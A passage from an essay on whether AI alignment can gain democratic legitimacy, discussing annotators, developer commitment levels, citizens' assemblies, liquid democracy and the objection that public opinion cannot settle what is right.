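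Sana and colleagues call the panel they drew by lottery from PRISM's participants a "democratic jury", but its members had finished rating replies before the lottery. Nobody had asked them to represent American adults, and most of them didn't live in the United States. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that a demographic match is only part of democratic legitimacy, partly because quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

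Ordinary annotators are even further from being representatives. They are paid, as legislators are, but a vendor may be able to drop them for giving unwelcome answers. Coyne replies that an institution can create a body with power over itself, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But members of those agencies often have legal protection against dismissal, which annotators working task by task lack.

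Annotators also don't normally deliberate. That alone can't deprive the pool of authority, because voters don't have to discuss an election before they vote. But voters can hear the arguments during a campaign, while an annotator may have only the replies on the screen.

Voters also know what their votes will decide, but an annotator who picks the more "helpful" reply may not know that the choice could become a general rule about how a chatbot treats religion. Coyne suggests making annotators' role clearer by asking them to answer as representatives of their community.

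Designers can usually overrule annotators. Coyne thinks annotators lack authority if designers can do this, choose them because they agree with the designers, or use worked examples to bring their answers into line. A company that selects annotators for agreement can't claim that their answers give it a public mandate.

For similar reasons, Steingrüber and Baum object to treating RLHF as a democratic procedure. It is a technique for putting standards into a model, and a company can use it to carry out the wishes of the public, a committee of philosophers or its own managers.

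#### Have developers agreed to be bound?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements by how much power a company or government hands over. Its running example is a set of rules about how far an AI system may go in trying to persuade people.

| Level | Who makes the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after a public process has made recommendations |
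| 2 | A public process, unless the company amends or vetoes the rules on grounds set in advance |
| 3 | A public process, whose rules bind the company if they are feasible |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A process clearly has authority in Coyne's sense from level 3 up, and arguably from level 2 if vetoes are rare. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as a process that informed the development of a model, which puts it at level 1. OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec is also at level 1, because an internal review could reject its results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that major developers have explored democratic governance of alignment but don't seem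 to have adopted it meaningfully. The consent that Coyne's argument requires is possible, but there is little sign that any large developer has given it.

A promise alone would not be enough, since a company could withdraw it after the first unwelcome result. Ovadya and colleagues say that an organisation has to commit itself publicly, build the process into its operations and find a legal or technical way to bind itself. It could limit the risk by agreeing to be bound for two years, or only on certain questions. They don't recommend the highest level everywhere, because a binding decision by a badly informed or unrepresentative group could do harm.

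Consent also has a downside for everyone else, because a company that hands a decision to a panel can say it had good reason not to interfere. Coyne notes that the public may prefer to keep responsibility with the company so that somebody remains answerable for harm.

A company can consent only for itself, and its users and the people its product affects haven't agreed to obey a panel. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether a model's rules coerce such people, using the example of a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. Someone who can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop isn't coerced. But if this assistant became the standard way to buy food, its makers would be imposing their values on people with no practical alternative. The case for public control is therefore stronger for a dominant chatbot than for one of many.

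### Elections, delegates and citizens' assemblies

Conitzer and colleagues set out three ways to choose people when a developer can't ask everyone: selecting a representative subset, holding an election, or letting people delegate their say to others.

Electing the respondents would give them a mandate that no annotator has, and voters could later remove them. But an election needs a list of eligible voters, and no company has one for everyone its chatbot affects. If few people voted, a small organised group could win most of the seats, and the elected body would then have much the same bias as a self-selected sample.

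With delegation, often called liquid democracy, people can pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. An applicant for a flat who has no time to study screening software could delegate to a tenants' union. This would bring in knowledge without excluding anyone, but one person can end up with too many votes. If 5,001 of 10,000 people delegated to the same celebrity, the celebrity would decide every question alone.

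Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. These bodies have expertise that a random panel lacks, though their leaders' views may differ from those of the people they speak for.

Citizens' assemblies come closest to what Coyne's argument requires. As Ovadya and colleagues describe them, an assembly receives a defined question and a defined population, its members are usually chosen by lot, and an independent organisation often runs it. The members know they are there to represent others, and they hear evidence and argue before they decide. They can't compare thousands of chatbot replies, so they are better suited to writing a few general rules. Annotators or a model could then apply those rules, extending the assembly's judgment instead of the company's.

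Governments often treat public recommendations as advice. When a European Citizens' Panel held its final session, the European Commission titled its announcement *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, and welcoming recommendations doesn't commit anyone to adopting them.

California instead opened its digital democracy programme to every resident in May 2026, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Their recommendations will "help guide" policy. Because the participants chose themselves, as the Moral Machine's did, and the state kept the final decision, the process lets Californians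 express their views but gives the participants no authority.

Some campaigners want to go much further. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance.

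A world assembly would first have to decide how to weight countries. If it had 1,000 members and allocated seats by population, India would have about 175 and Luxembourg would probably have none. Independence from governments would protect the members from political pressure, but governments are most able to make a laboratory comply with the assembly's decisions.

### Whether public opinion can settle what is right

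Even a perfectly representative assembly could make an immoral decision. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that designers who derive a machine's ethics from people's preferences commit the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as inferring what ought to be from what is. The fact that most people approve of something doesn't imply that it is right. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values, but Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people regularly cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

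Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply the argument to the Moral Machine. Suppose people in some culture place less value on the lives of an ethnic minority. A car that followed their preferences would reproduce the prejudice. The site's designers avoided this by leaving race out of the dilemmas, but Kim and colleagues point out that the omission was itself an ethical choice. In their view, the data are therefore neither an accurate record of a culture's values nor a sound basis for ethics. A more representative sample would only measure the prejudice more precisely.

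This objection is strong against treating a survey as proof of what is right, but weaker against the argument for authority, which doesn't require the majority to be right. A legislature can pass a foolish law that people still have reason to obey. But few people think a legislature's authority is unlimited, so a panel with authority would need limits too.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes training models to be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, whatever the public prefers. People's differing values could still shape a model's language, its conventions, and how it handles trade-offs on which several positions are legitimate. This resembles a constitution that protects some principles from majority vote. But someone has to decide which trade-offs are legitimate. Requiring lawfulness also brings public opinion back in through the legislatures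 that make the law, and laws have permitted slavery.

The best reply on behalf of the public is that a developer's private choice needs justification too. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if we knew which rules were right, a developer could justify using them on that basis. But reasonable people and moral theories disagree, so no one can offer this justification. A company that dismisses a survey because the public might be wrong still has to explain why its own staff are more likely to be right. Hiring ethicists may not help, since Kim, Donaldson and Hooker cite research in which professional ethicists' intuitions didn't differ markedly from other people's.

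The lack of a justification doesn't automatically mean the public should decide, though. Steingrüber and Baum describe an alternative in which experts score each option under several moral views and weight the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a company is 70 percent confident in the view that a chatbot may tell a comforting lie to a dying patient, and 30 percent confident in the view that the lie would be a serious wrong. It scores the lie at 2 under the first view and −10 under the second, and scores telling the truth at 0 under both.

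expected value of lying = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6

The chatbot should therefore tell the truth. The method handles doubt openly, but the company chose the percentages and scores, so critics can still ask what gave it the right to choose them.

Democratic procedures have a similar weakness. They assume that every vote should count equally, and a vote can't justify that moral assumption without relying on it. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that the principles everyone accepts may be too thin to regulate an AI system. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, and preventing any one system from becoming so dominant that people can't avoid its values.

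One of their suggestions is to let the public identify the considerations that matter, then let experts add any that were missed or veto some. For the landlords' chatbot, landlords and applicants could say what a fair choice of tenant should take into account. Lawyers could remove anything that breaks discrimination law, and a randomly chosen panel could decide by binding vote how much the remaining considerations should count.
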